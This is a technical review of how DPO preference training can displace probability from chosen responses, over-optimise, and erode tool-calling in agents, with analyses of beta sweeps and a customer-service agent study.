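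In the text experiment closest to the problem with agents, Razin and colleagues tried to make two models refuse unsafe requests more often. For each request, the model generated two responses, and a judge model labelled each as a refusal or not. A refusal was preferred to a non-refusal, and if both responses had the same label, a reward model chose between them. This produced about 370 training pairs, and the researchers trained for one pass over them with a beta of 0.1.

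The refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT, with similar falls on held-out prompts. Both models already refused most of the requests, so in over 70% of the pairs both responses were refusals. Training the models to prefer one refusal over another lowered the probability of the chosen refusals and raised that of compliant answers. Breaking ties at random gave similar results, so the reward model's ranking of refusals was not the cause.

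Refusing, like calling a tool, is a single decision that is usually made near the start of a response and shared by many differently worded responses. The experiment shows that training on a few hundred pairs can destroy such a behaviour even though no pair ranks a response without it above a response with it. The experiment does not show how often this happens, and Razin and colleagues say they do not claim it is universal.

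### The squeezing effect

*Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2024) gives a different explanation, based on the softmax. When a gradient step pushes one option down, every other option's score rises in proportion to its current probability. Options that are already likely gain the most, and the rest can lose probability even though nothing pushed against them. The table shows this effect for an invented choice between four options, with a push of the same size against option R in both cases.

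| Option | R rare: before | R rare: after | R common: before | R common: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 95.7% | 51% | 73.0% |
| B | 6% | 2.8% | 6% | 5.5% |
| C | 3% | 1.3% | 3% | 2.7% |
| R (pushed down) | 1% | 0.2% | 40% | 18.9% |

If R is rare, its probability can fall by less than one percentage point, yet A's rises by almost six, mostly because B's and C's fall. If R is common, B and C hardly change. Ren and Sutherland call this the squeezing effect and prove it for logistic regression. They argue that it makes DPO risky when other models or people wrote the responses, since the model being trained may give them low probability from the start.

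They looked for the effect in models with 0.4 to 2.8 billion parameters, trained on 5,000 pairs. For 500 of the prompts, they tracked many kinds of response, including the chosen and rejected ones, rephrasings of both, and unrelated sentences. All of these kinds became less probable during DPO. To find out where the probability went, they took the model's most likely next token at each position in the chosen response. The total log-probability of those tokens rose from −113 to −63 over eight passes through the data.

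*Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) attributes the harm to continuing to push down rejected responses that are already extremely unlikely, and *SPS* (2026) describes the same effect in reinforcement learning. On a small dataset, repeated passes could make rejected responses this unlikely even when the model generated them itself. The gradient weight should restrain further updates by then, but *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), a study of models that process both images and text, argues that this restraint is often too weak.

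Razin and colleagues object that squeezing cannot explain displacement in the simplest case. DPO pushes the chosen response up while pushing the rejected one down. When both are single tokens after the same prompt, the effects of the two pushes on all other scores cancel. If B is the chosen option in the left half of the table, its score rises by 1, R's falls by 1 and the other scores stay the same, so B's probability rises from 6% to about 15%. Razin and colleagues prove that the chosen token's probability cannot fall in this setting if the hidden embedding stays fixed.

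The objection is sound for single tokens but does not rule out squeezing in longer responses. After the first token that differs, the chosen and rejected responses continue from different texts, so the pushes no longer act on the same set of scores. Ren and Sutherland accept that the effect is more complicated in longer responses.

Squeezing is also a limited explanation for missing tool calls, because it strengthens whatever the model already favours. If a model calls a tool with probability 0.95, squeezing should make the call more likely. It would remove calls mainly on tasks where the model already prefers prose, as with the small Qwen model that Chen and colleagues found calling tools at a rate of 0.07.

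*MaPPO* (2025) recounts another explanation, from later work by Rafailov and colleagues, in which DPO inevitably makes chosen responses less likely. Averaged over responses that the reference model generates, the log-ratio equals minus a KL divergence, so any training that changes the model takes this average below zero. But the average covers everything the reference model produces, and the chosen responses are a selected part of it. They can become more likely if the probabilities of other responses fall further, as happened in the low-scoring subsets that Razin and colleagues trained on.

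### Held-out responses and benign displacement

Displacement also occurs outside the training pairs. Yang and colleagues found that DPO lowered the average log-probability of both chosen and rejected responses on UltraFeedback's test set. They also measured perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token, for which lower values are better. On the chosen test responses, it was 18.996 after DPO and 4.475 after their own variant, which gives the rejected reward slightly less weight in the loss. The difference is about 1.4 nats per token, or about 145 nats over a 100-token response. Both figures were measured after preference training, so they do not show how far DPO had moved the model from its starting point.

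Even so, the models answered questions better after DPO. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4o scored answers to conversational questions out of ten, Llama 3-8B rose from 5.64 to 6.51 and Qwen 2-7B from 5.88 to 6.88. A model can assign lower probability to the chosen responses and still write good answers, because an open question has many of them.

Razin and colleagues argue that almost any displacement is harmful when only a few responses are correct, as in mathematics, where DPO has often lowered scores. A tool call also usually has far fewer acceptable versions than a chat reply, which suggests that displacement is more likely to harm an agent than a chatbot.

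### When the rejected response is a tool call

Suppose a developer wants to stop an agent from inventing tool calls. The training prompts offer no suitable tool, the rejected response is a call, and the chosen response is a plain reply. Training then directly lowers the probability of the marker that opens a call, and may also lower it on prompts that need a call.

The theory that Razin and colleagues develop for several prompts covers this case if one treats the first token as the whole response. Write T for the opening marker, P for the first token of a prose reply, h for the hidden embedding of a prompt that needs a call, and k for that of a training prompt where the call was rejected. Their formulas imply that a training step on k changes the log-odds of a call on the other prompt, log(P(T)/P(P)), in proportion to

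−2 h·k

Over the same step, the log-odds of the plain reply on the training prompt itself grow in proportion to

2 k·k + |W_P − W_T|²

Dividing the size of the first quantity by the second gives the share of the gap that carries over from one prompt to another. The share is zero if the hidden embeddings are unrelated, and it grows as they become more alike. Whether the other prompt needs a call affects the share only if the model represents that need in h. Two requests about flights, one with a lookup function available and one without, could easily have similar embeddings.

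Pairs in which the call is the chosen response have the opposite effect. In a dataset that contains both kinds of pair, like the one for *The Reasoning Trap*, the two effects partly offset each other, and the loss favours distinguishing the two situations. If calls appear only as rejected responses, nothing in the dataset pushes the marker's probability back up.

Text experiments give some support for leakage between prompts. When Ren and Sutherland fine-tuned a model on only good answers, the answer to one training question also became steadily more likely as a response to other questions. During DPO, rephrasings of rejected responses fell in probability faster than rephrasings of chosen ones, though the model had trained on neither set of rephrasings. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) applies Ren and Sutherland's analysis to over-refusal, in which a model refuses harmless requests.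 It restricts the analysis to the first token of the response, where many models decide whether to call a tool.

### When both responses are tool calls

Suppose the chosen response looks up a flight on the right date and the rejected one looks it up on the wrong date. The calls are similar, so displacement may well lower the probability of both. This does not necessarily make the model less likely to call a tool at all.

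If both responses begin with the opening marker, its log-probability appears in both of the sums that DPO compares and cancels from the log-ratio gap, so the loss has no direct effect on the marker's probability. Both calls could become less likely entirely because of later tokens, such as the date, while the marker stays at 0.95. The model would then probably still make a call, but with the wrong arguments. It would stop calling only if updates to the later tokens also changed the hidden embedding from which it predicts the marker.

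The refusal experiment shows that training on two similar responses can make a model lose a behaviour they share. But refusals can begin with different words, so the terms for their first tokens need not cancel in the loss as those for a shared tool-call marker do. The experiment is a closer comparison for agents that write out reasoning before calling a tool, because the marker then follows different text in each response. The marker's terms no longer cancel, and training can raise its probability after one text and lower it after the other.

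### A worked example

The numbers in this illustration are assumptions. On a task that needs a tool, the model calls it with probability 0.95 and otherwise declines, so the log-odds of a call are log(0.95/0.05), or 2.94. Training continues until the margin reaches 5. A tenth of the log-ratio gap becomes a general shift against the marker that opens a tool call.

At a beta of 0.1, the gap is 50 nats, so the shift is 5 nats. This lowers the log-odds to −2.06 and the probability of the call to 0.11. At a beta of 0.5, the gap is only 10 nats, so the shift is 1 nat. The log-odds are then 1.94 and the probability is 0.87.

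The result depends heavily on the leak:

| Share of the gap that leaks | Probability of the call, beta 0.1 | Probability of the call, beta 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| 5% | 0.61 | 0.92 |
| 10% | 0.11 | 0.87 |
| 20% | below 0.001 | 0.72 |

A call and a refusal become equally likely at a leak of 5.9% with a beta of 0.1, and at 29% with a beta of 0.5. If the model always picks its most likely token, it keeps making the call until the leak reaches that point, then stops. The needed-call rate on similar tasks could therefore stay high for most of a run and drop sharply near the end.

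For Tang's failed run, the same assumptions give a call probability of 0.40 if the logged margin already includes beta and 0.92 if it does not.

Assuming a constant leak is probably too pessimistic for large margins. Early in training, a model may raise the margin by learning something general, such as calling tools less often. In later passes over the data, it may instead memorise the wording of individual pairs, which should affect other prompts less. The share that leaks would then shrink as the margin grows.

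### Evidence that would refute the account

Text experiments have shown directly that chosen responses can become less probable while the loss improves, that the drop is larger when the chosen and rejected responses have similar representations, and that a model can lose a behaviour that most of its training pairs share. The argument also relies on inferences that lowering the probability of a rejected tool call lowers the probability of the tool-call marker on tasks that need a call, that this shift is large enough to change what the model does, and that it grows with the log-ratio gap.

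Testing those steps requires measuring the log-probabilities of the opening marker and of the likely prose openings throughout training, on a fixed set of tasks that need a tool. Ordinary logs record the chosen reward, and a fall in it indicates that whole chosen responses have become less probable, but not which tokens lost the probability. If the model called tools less often on these tasks while the marker stayed more probable than the prose openings, the account would be wrong for that model. For a model that reasons before it calls, the measurements must include the position where the call would begin.

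Varying beta would test this account more sharply. If the account is right, two runs with different betas should lose about as many calls when they reach the same log-ratio gap. At the same margin, the run with the lower beta should lose more. If the number of lost calls depended only on the margin, regardless of beta, the assumption that a share of the gap leaks would be wrong.

A developer could also train on two datasets of equal size, one with calls among the rejected responses and one without. If needed calls disappeared equally fast in both, the direct push on the marker could not be the main cause. If squeezing is the cause, calls should become more likely on tasks where they were already more likely than prose, and less likely on tasks where prose was more likely. A similar fall in the log-odds of a call on both kinds of task would instead suggest a general shift against the marker.

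## Controlled experiments on over-optimisation in text tasks

Experiments on summarisation and question answering can show over-optimisation directly, because researchers measure quality at several points in a training run. In the largest set of runs, summaries got better and then worse within one pass through the data. Later experiments varied beta and reached different conclusions about which values are safe. None of these experiments involved tools, so they show how DPO can damage a model in general but not how it affects tool calls.

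### Summaries that improve and then get worse

The founding experiment, led by the first author of the original DPO paper, appears in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024). The group trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using 92,000 pairs of summaries. For each size they tried seven values of beta and three losses: DPO, IPO and sequence likelihood calibration (SLiC), which stops widening a pair's reward margin once it reaches 1. Each run made one pass through the data, or about 720 updates of 128 pairs.

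At four points during training and at the end, the models summarised 256 posts from outside the training set. GPT-4 compared each summary with the one in the dataset, and a model's win rate was the share of its summaries that GPT-4 preferred. The researchers also measured each model's KL divergence from the reference model.

For all three losses, the win rate of the models' summaries rose and then fell as KL divergence from the reference model increased. In runs with a low beta, which lets the model move furthest from the reference, the win rate peaked after a quarter of the data, or about 180 updates, then fell while the KL divergence kept rising.

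No pair had appeared twice by then, so memorising repeated pairs cannot explain the decline. Repeated passes over a small dataset would make the decline worse.

With 256 posts, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about three percentage points, so a small drop between two checkpoints could be chance. The hump is less likely to be chance, because it recurred across losses and model sizes. DPO and SLiC also produced it with a different model, Gemma 2 2B, on a dataset of conversations.

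Rafailov and colleagues fitted the win rates with a formula that Gao and colleagues had used for reward models:

R(d) = d · (a − b · log d), where d is the square root of the KL divergence

The constants a and b are fitted to the data, and b is unrelated to DPO's beta. Whatever their values, the curve returns to its starting level when the KL divergence is e², or about 7.4, times its value at the peak. The formula had half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence, but a quadratic in d fitted about as well, so the experiment does not show that this formula is the best one. The formula also cannot predict where the peak will be before someone has trained and tested the models.

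SLiC over-optimised about as much as DPO, although its loss stops decreasing once the margin reaches 1. A margin of 1 allows a log-ratio gap of 10 nats at a beta of 0.1 and 100 nats at 0.01, so the model may have over-optimised before reaching this limit. IPO, which also has a finite target, stayed closer to the reference model at the same beta and was less prone to over-optimisation.

### Model size and simple cues

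At the same beta, the smallest model moved much further from the reference model than the larger ones did, and its summaries began to get worse almost immediately. The 6.9-billion-parameter model showed little or no over-optimisation with IPO.

Rafailov and colleagues also tested how much the implicit reward depended on length. They had each model write summaries and fitted a straight line relating the summaries' log-ratios to their lengths. Length explained more of the variation in log-ratios for smaller models and for models that training had kept closer to the reference model. The researchers suggest that models rely on simple features of the data when they have little capacity or are kept close to the reference.

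A length penalty changed the relation between KL divergence and win rate in the 2.8-billion-parameter model, but over-optimisation remained and may have become worse, so length was not the only cue involved.

In an agent's training data, the presence of a tool call could be another simple cue, like response length. A small model might learn to prefer responses without calls instead of learning when a call is necessary. If Rafailov and colleagues' explanation is right, raising beta could encourage this shortcut even while it limits the total change to the model. Their experiment tested only length, so applying the explanation to tool calls remains a conjecture.

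As the chosen summaries in the held-out data became less probable, an effect called likelihood displacement, the win rate first rose and then fell. Some displacement therefore accompanied improvement, so a falling chosen reward is not enough reason to stop a run.

A toy experiment tested preference training with an extreme shortage of data. A small recurrent network chose one of three actions at each of three steps, which gives 27 possible paths. The researchers fine-tuned it on three of these paths, then trained it on a single preference pair. Under DPO, IPO and SLiC, a substantial share of the probability moved to paths outside the pair, and the chosen path often lost probability. Repeated DPO runs distributed the probability differently. The trends were similar at betas of 0.01, 0.1 and 0.5, which supports the theoretical point that beta does little to control responses missing from the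 data. The network is too small for the results to indicate how much probability would move in a language model.

### Four sweeps over beta

Four studies from 2026 varied beta on larger models. In *GAW-PO*, Dutulescu, Ruseti and colleagues measured general ability after training on a large mixed dataset. In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues measured whether a model's confidence in factual answers matched its accuracy. In *VA-DPO*, Kim trained a model to write in a specified emotional tone. Pollanen scored models on short test questions about logic, arithmetic, output format and similar skills.

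| Sweep | Model and training | Betas | Effect of beta under DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutulescu and colleagues | 7 billion parameters; 209,000 pairs, one pass | Seven, from 0.2 to 0.002 | Best average over eleven benchmarks near 0.02; almost all performance lost at 0.002 |
| Huang and colleagues | 7 billion parameters; 3,000 pairs, one pass | 0.20, 0.10 and 0.05 | Confidence became less reliable as beta fell |
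| Pollanen | Three models with 7 billion parameters; 200 updates of 4 pairs, adapter only | Thirteen, from 0.1 to 0.0005 | One model's logic score was above zero only at some betas between 0.008 and 0.012 |
| Kim | 8 billion parameters; 5,002 pairs in the main run, adapter only | 0.5, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05 | Distance from the target emotion stayed between 0.092 and 0.099 |

Dutulescu and colleagues found that coding, reasoning and question answering all fell close to the bottom of their ranges at the lowest beta, so the model had not traded one skill for another. The best beta was 0.02, a fifth of the common setting of 0.1, and performance was already falling sharply at 0.01.

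The beta at which this collapse occurs may depend on the learning rate. The sweep used 0.00001, five times the rate in the same paper's main DPO run. A lower rate might have moved the collapse to a lower beta or prevented it. Training with a modified loss that pushes less strongly against rejected responses did not collapse even at a beta of 0.002, which suggests that a low beta is harmful mainly in combination with a stronger push.

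Huang and colleagues tested their models on 22,267 factual questions. They measured calibration error by grouping answers by confidence and averaging the difference between the model's confidence and its accuracy. With one pass of DPO, this error rose from 0.357 to 0.378 and accuracy fell from 47.8% to 47.1%. The number of wrong answers given with at least 95% confidence rose only slightly, from 1,615 to 1,641.

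Longer training did more damage:

| Passes through the data | Accuracy | Wrong answers with at least 95% confidence | Calibration error | First-token margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.6% | 1,630 | 0.282 | 3.61 |
| 3 | 46.8% | 1,890 | 0.324 | 3.92 |
| 5 | 45.8% | 2,045 | 0.354 | 4.12 |
| 8 | 43.8% | 2,409 | 0.391 | 4.38 |
| 10 | 42.9% | 2,137 | 0.410 | 4.51 |

The calibration error after one pass is 0.282 in this comparison but 0.378 in the other, so figures from the two can't be compared directly. Within this run, accuracy fell steadily as DPO training continued, which is good evidence that extra passes can harm a model.

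The first-token margin in the last column is the difference between the scores of the two most likely first tokens of an answer. Unlike the DPO reward margin, it involves neither a preference pair nor a reference model. A difference of 3.61 makes the most likely token 37 times as likely as the second most likely, and a difference of 4.51 makes it 91 times as likely.

If an agent decides whether to call a tool at its first token, the first-token margin would reflect that decision more directly than the reward margin. A growing first-token margin makes the call less likely when a prose opening ranks first and the tool-call marker second, and more likely when the marker ranks first. Huang and colleagues measured only factual answers, and they saw no runaway growth in one model, Qwen3-8B.

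Pollanen's results for Mistral-7B seem to show that only a narrow range of beta values works well. The logic score was −0.40 at a beta of 0.0005, +0.16 at 0.008 and −0.38 at 0.1. A positive score means the model assigned more probability per token to correct answers than to incorrect ones.

This band is based on three test questions. When Pollanen repeated the training at a beta of 0.006 with five random seeds, the logic score had a standard deviation of about 0.13, almost as large as the highest score in the main sweep. At a beta of 0.009, which lies between two values that gave positive scores, the score was −0.06. The results are stronger evidence of variation between runs than of a precise critical value for beta.

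Other skills and models followed different patterns. Mistral's score on questions containing a negation fell from 4.25 at the lowest beta to 2.02 at the highest, while arithmetic changed little. LLaMA-2-7B's logic score stayed negative, and Qwen-1.5-7B changed smoothly. Pollanen reports that accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, peaked at a beta of 0.02, where Mistral's logic score was "strongly negative". The published table gives that score as only −0.02, so this conflict between benchmark and skill is weak.

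Pollanen then tested whether the order of training matters. One group of models trained for 200 steps at a beta of 0.01, and another trained for 200 steps at 0.02 and then 200 more at 0.01. Over five seeds, the average logic score was +0.29 in the first group and −0.12 in the second. Pollanen concludes that exposure to the higher beta caused lasting damage, but the second group also trained for twice as long, so ordinary over-optimisation could account for the result. A third group trained for 400 steps at 0.01 would have separated the two explanations.

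Kim had a model write several responses to each prompt and used a separate model to score their emotional tone on two scales, from negative to positive and from calm to excited. The response closer to the target tone became the chosen one. With prompting alone, the average distance from the target was 0.138. After training, it was between 0.092 and 0.099 at every beta, so training the model mattered far more than the choice of beta.

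That measure is close to what the pairs rewarded, so it could stay flat while other qualities changed. At a beta of 0.1, a judge model rated the trained model's relevance at 3.11 out of 5, compared with 3.68 for the prompted model, and naturalness also fell. The score on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, did not change. Kim's lowest beta was 2.5 times the value that performed best in Dutulescu and colleagues' experiments. The two results are therefore compatible, since DPO may tolerate a wide range of moderate betas and fail at lower ones.

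### Why the best beta changes

In *β-DPO* (2024), pairs with a large quality gap between the two responses needed a higher beta. This may be because the log-ratio gap in the ideal solution equals the true reward difference divided by beta. A reward difference of 4 gives a log-ratio gap of 40 nats at a beta of 0.1, and beta would have to rise to 0.4 to reduce that gap to 10 nats.

An agent's dataset can mix pairs with large and small differences in quality. A correct database lookup is far better than an invented answer, while two lookups may differ only in an optional argument. A beta low enough for the model to learn the small difference lets it move much further on the large one. A single beta for the whole dataset is therefore a compromise, and the best value changes when the developer adds or removes pairs. When labels are perfectly consistent, even a high beta sets no upper limit on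 the log-probability gap between preferred and rejected responses, so adjusting beta helps only if training stops early.

Response length matters too, because DPO adds up log-probabilities over tokens. A gap of 10 nats spread evenly over a pair of responses changes each token by 0.01 nats if they are 500-token answers, but by 0.25 nats if they are 20-token tool calls. A beta that worked for long chat replies may therefore allow much larger changes to individual tokens in short calls. If the responses differ in only one or two tokens, the change can be even more concentrated.

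The training recipe also differs between studies. Rafailov and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.0000005, a twentieth of the rate Dutulescu and colleagues used in their sweep. Both used optimisers that rescale gradients, so the learning rate largely set the size of each step. Kim and Pollanen trained only adapters. A best beta from any of these studies is specific to that study's combination of model, data, learning rate and training length.

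The best beta also depends on the measure. In Pollanen's sweep, Mistral kept to a required output format best at the lowest beta, where its logic score was among the worst. A developer who chose beta by a chat benchmark could similarly miss a loss of tool calls.

### Whether margin growth shows learning

A model must increase its reward margins somewhat to learn from its preference pairs. *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization* (2025) offers the best case for treating faster growth as a good sign. Preference variance measures how much the strength of preference varies between pairs of responses to the same prompt. When all the responses are about equally good, the variance is low and DPO can make only small updates. Models trained on prompts with high variance increased their margins faster and also performed better.

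That result compares different training data. Margins grew faster on prompts the models could learn more from, and the models benefited from those prompts. It does not show that a model keeps improving as its margins grow on one fixed dataset. Margin growth can be fast and useful in the first hundred updates of a run, then harmful in the next hundred.

The checkpoints from Rafailov and colleagues provide a more direct test. For DPO and SLiC, they found little or no relation between the win rate and how accurately the implicit reward ranked held-out pairs. IPO showed a weak relation, but only because larger models both ranked pairs better and wrote better summaries, and it disappeared among models of the same size. The DPO loss predicted the win rate no better. Since that loss depends only on the reward margins, the margins are unlikely to have been much better predictors.

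The implicit reward also generalises poorly. *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model Induced by Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) compares it with separately trained reward models. Both kinds of reward fit their training pairs about equally well, but the implicit reward is less accurate on pairs from unfamiliar sources. A margin can therefore grow because the model has learned features that distinguish good responses from bad ones only in the training set.

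Pollanen reports the stronger result that higher margins went with worse abilities. Across the thirteen beta values, the correlation between the final margin and the logic score was −0.91 for LLaMA-2-7B. For Mistral, the margin's correlation was −0.70 with output format and −0.64 with negation, but +0.27 with logic.

These correlations compare runs with different betas, so they depend on whether the margins include beta. If they do, converting Mistral's margins to log-ratio gaps changes the correlations with format and negation to about +0.65 and +0.58. If they don't, the correlations remain negative. Mistral's high scores at the lowest beta fit the second reading better, because the first implies a gap of 2,800 nats, which would probably have lowered them. Either way, beta changes along with the margin, so the correlations cannot show that margin growth caused the loss of ability.

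Individual margins do not identify good training pairs either, because sorting pairs by margin would mix useful and useless examples at both ends. A pair may have a small margin because it teaches something difficult, because its label is wrong, or because the two responses are equally good. It may have a large margin because the model has learned a useful distinction, because the model has memorised the pair, or because the rejected response was obviously bad.

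### What a trainer can use the margin for

A margin that stays near zero may mean that the learning rate is too low, that some labels are reversed, or that the pairs contain no difference the model can detect. Comparing margins on training pairs and held-out pairs can show whether the model is memorising the training pairs. If both margins reach 1.2 after the first pass, but after the fifth the training margin is 5.0 and the held-out margin is 1.3, most of the later growth in the training margin has come from memorisation. If both margins keep growing, memorisation is less likely, but the model may still be moving towards bad responses that neither set contains.

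Dividing the margin by beta shows how far the model has moved on those pairs. To estimate its movement on responses outside the pairs, a trainer can have the model answer a set of prompts and average the log-ratios of its answers. This average estimates the KL divergence that Rafailov and colleagues plotted. The KL divergence at which quality began to fall varied with the model's size and the loss, so the estimate does not provide a stopping point.

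The margin cannot show when to stop training, which abilities the model has lost, or whether it still calls its tools. A trainer has to test checkpoints on enough real tasks to detect the expected loss. If the needed-call rate falls from 95% to 90%, it takes separate samples of about 220 tasks at each checkpoint for the drop to reach two standard errors. Using the same tasks at both checkpoints usually reduces that number, because differences in difficulty between tasks cancel.

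## Reports from tool-using agents trained on small preference sets

Few published DPO runs on small preference sets involve agents that call tools, and the sixteen by Tang are the most informative. In the three runs with published logs, higher margins went with worse results on customer-service tasks, which is consistent with over-optimisation. But Tang reported only task success, not how often the models called their tools, and other reports omit this too. Some agents improved after DPO on a thousand pairs or more.

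### A customer-service agent

Tang used tau2-bench, a test in which an agent talks to a simulated customer, calls a company's tools and earns a reward if the task ends in the right state. The test has 50 airline tasks, 114 retail, 114 telecom and 97 banking. Each attempt is limited to 50 steps.

The agent was Qwen3.5-9B inside a control system called ToolGraph. ToolGraph adds a planning prompt with rules such as looking up a reservation before cancelling it. At each turn the model can also write up to three candidate actions, and a scoring rule picks one. ToolGraph raised the average reward from 0.304 to 0.338, and DPO raised it further to 0.355, about six more tasks out of 375. The airline score rose from 0.667 to 0.713 and the retail score from 0.289 to 0.319, while the telecom score hardly changed.

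A gain of this size could be luck, because Tang deployed the checkpoint with the highest reward of the sixteen, measured on the same tasks. If a checkpoint's average over three rounds of testing has a standard error of 0.01 (it would be 0.014 if all attempts were independent), the best of sixteen equally good checkpoints would score about 0.018 above their true average by chance. That is slightly more than DPO's gain of 0.017. Some of the sixteen were clearly bad, so luck probably accounts for less than 0.018.

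The pairs also came from the benchmark's own tasks, so the gain does not show that the agent would do better on new ones. The failed runs got worse on the same benchmark, even though this overlap gave DPO its best chance of helping.

### Building the pairs

Each pair contrasts a failed and a successful attempt at the same task. Tang's software first searches the successful attempts for a turn in a similar state to one in the failed attempt, with the same customer or booking record, the same pending goal and at least 40% overlap in known information. If it finds none, it compares the two conversations message by message until they diverge. The conversation up to that turn becomes the prompt, the successful attempt's next action is the chosen response, and the failed attempt's action is the rejected one.

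When the software matches similar states, the rejected action comes from a different conversation than the prompt. The model may have been unlikely to take that action after this prompt, and Ren and Sutherland's squeezing effect is most harmful when the rejected response is improbable.

The software classifies failures by symptom, including fetching the same data twice and spending three or more turns in a row only reading data. In these two cases, the rejected action is probably a lookup. Training on such a pair directly discourages tool calls if the chosen action is a message to the customer, but hardly does so if it is a different call. Tang does not report how many pairs there are of each kind, so the dataset's overall effect on tool calling is unknown.

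Pairs built from whole attempts can also be mislabelled. Suppose the failed agent checks an order's status where the successful one asks for an address, then fails ten turns later by refunding the wrong item. Marking the status check as rejected would teach the model to avoid a correct call. Tang used tau2-bench's annotations of correct actions to discard a candidate pair if the rejected action was correct or if the successful attempt already contained an error. This removed 57% of candidate pairs in retail, 26% in airline, 14% in telecom and 12% in banking.

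A developer without such annotations could therefore train on many misleading pairs. Tang credits the filter with part of DPO's gain but did not publish a run without it. The paper's pseudocode applies the filter only when the software has lined up two conversations, not when it has matched similar states, so some wrong labels may have remained.

### Matching the training prompt to the agent's prompt

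Tang's early adapter, trained without the planning prompt, lowered the reward from 0.349 to 0.296, equivalent to about 20 of 375 tasks. The later pairs included the prompt, and the best adapter trained on them raised the reward.

The mismatch is a plausible cause, because the DPO loss does not control what the model does after a different prompt. But Tang also rebuilt ToolGraph between the two versions, and did not isolate the effect of the mismatch by retraining the later adapter without the planning prompt.

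The length limits may also have brought back part of the mismatch. The software accepted pairs with up to 8,192 tokens of prompt and chosen response, but the maximum length in training was 4,096. If the training software shortened long examples by removing tokens from the beginning, some of them would have lost the planning prompt.

The starting value of 0.349 is also higher than the 0.338 that Tang reports for ToolGraph in the main results. Tang doesn't explain the difference, which is about two-thirds the size of the gain from DPO.

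### Three of the sixteen runs

The sixteen runs covered four betas from 0.05 to 0.20, three learning rates and four lengths from 60 to 200 steps. A full grid would have needed 48 runs. Tang published training figures for three of them:

| | Deployed run | Longer run | Failed run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| Learning rate | 0.000005 | 0.000005 | 0.000008 |
| Steps | 100 | 150 | 150 |
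| Chosen reward | +0.03 | −0.28 | −1.16 |
| Reward margin | 2.83 | 3.93 | 5.05 |
| Rejected reward (chosen reward minus margin) | −2.80 | −4.21 | −6.21 |
| Preference accuracy | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| Reported result | Best average reward | Banking reward fell to 0.01 | "Catastrophic forgetting" in airline and retail |

In all three runs, the margin came from making the rejected actions less likely. In the deployed run, the likelihood of the chosen actions barely changed. Between the deployed run and the longer one, the margin grew by 1.10 because the rejected reward fell by 1.41 while the chosen reward fell by only 0.31. That fall in the chosen reward is likelihood displacement in an agent, and it occurred on pairs where the chosen response was an action that had worked.

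The failed run differs from the deployed run in beta, learning rate and length, so these figures don't show which setting caused the damage. The longer run differs from the deployed run only in length, which makes it the better comparison, but its reported harm is in banking, where the deployed checkpoint solved about seven of the 97 tasks per round and the longer run about one. If each figure came from a single round, chance would produce a difference at least this large about one time in fifteen. Tang gives no airline or retail scores for the failed run, so the size of its forgetting is unknown.

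Banking probably supplied few of the pairs, because the agent rarely succeeded there and the software can build a pair only when it has a successful attempt. A collapse in banking would therefore fit the theory that DPO does the most damage where the data provide little evidence.

Chance differences between training runs may also be large. In *Agentic-DPO*, Chen and Yuille (2026) trained the same base model on retail tasks from tau-bench, the predecessor of tau2-bench. When they applied an existing method that uses DPO on whole attempts, the success rate averaged 20.9% over three random seeds, with a standard deviation of 11.8 percentage points. Tang compares single actions, which may be more stable, but reports no repeated training runs, so a second seed could have changed which settings looked safe.

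### The sign of the chosen reward

Tang recommends choosing checkpoints whose chosen reward is positive. A negative value means the successful actions have become less likely on average, which a growing margin or high preference accuracy can hide.

The sign has a practical advantage over the margin, because multiplying by beta does not change it. The magnitude still depends on whether the logged figures include beta. On geometric average, the failed run's chosen actions became about a third as likely if the figures exclude beta, and less than 1/2,000 as likely if they include it. The figures may include beta, since Tang used PEFT, a companion library to TRL, and TRL's logs include it. But the paper does not name the training software.

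The three published runs do not show that the chosen reward is a better signal than the margin. Between the deployed run and the failed run, the chosen reward falls from each run to the next while the margin rises, so keeping the margin below 3 would select the same checkpoint. The learning rate multiplied by the number of training steps, a rough measure of how far training could move the weights, also ranks the runs in this order. The runs do count against treating a higher margin as better. Tang's stronger claim, that the chosen reward was the most useful of the signals, depends on the thirteen runs whose figures are missing. Runs where the two signals conflict, such as one with a high margin and a positive chosen reward, would test that claim.

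Zero is also not a natural boundary for every dataset. The chosen actions in this study came from the agent itself, so it already gave many of them a high probability. If the reference model gives an action a probability of 60%, its log-ratio cannot rise above 0.51 nats, but it can fall without limit. An average near zero is therefore about the best a trainer can expect. If people or a stronger model wrote the chosen responses, the chosen reward could rise much further and stay positive while the agent lost other skills.

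A falling chosen reward can also be harmless, as it was for a time in Rafailov and colleagues' summarisation runs. A fall is probably more informative for tool calls than for summarisation, but nobody has compared the two directly.

An average can also hide a strongly negative chosen reward on a single pair. If nine pairs have a chosen reward of +0.2 and one has −1.5, the average is +0.03, the same as in the deployed run. The pair with the negative reward could be the only example of a particular lookup. Tang does not say whether the figures come from the training pairs or the validation pairs, and a value this close to zero could easily have a different sign on the other set.

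### Task success and tool calls

The failed run succeeded at fewer tasks, but it did not necessarily make fewer tool calls. An agent can fail an airline task by skipping a lookup, calling the wrong tool, entering the wrong date or cancelling a booking against company policy. These errors would all lower the reward in the same way.

ToolGraph's choice between candidates could also hide a fall in the model's tendency to call tools. A candidate that contains a tool call starts with a score of 1.0, and a candidate with only text starts with 0.5. If only one of three candidates contains a call, ToolGraph will still choose it unless penalties for repeated or premature calls lower its score enough. Suppose training lowers the probability that the model writes a needed call from 95% to 50%. With three independent candidates, at least one would still contain the call 87.5% of the time. The system's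 call rate would drop much less than the model's, and a developer who later removed ToolGraph would see the full drop.

A count of all tool calls would also be misleading. About half of the telecom attempts ran out of steps, both before and after DPO. In almost all of those, the agent spent its steps looking up one phone line after another and carried out none of the actions required to fix the customer's problem. A needed-call rate would count these attempts as failures, but the average number of calls per task would not.

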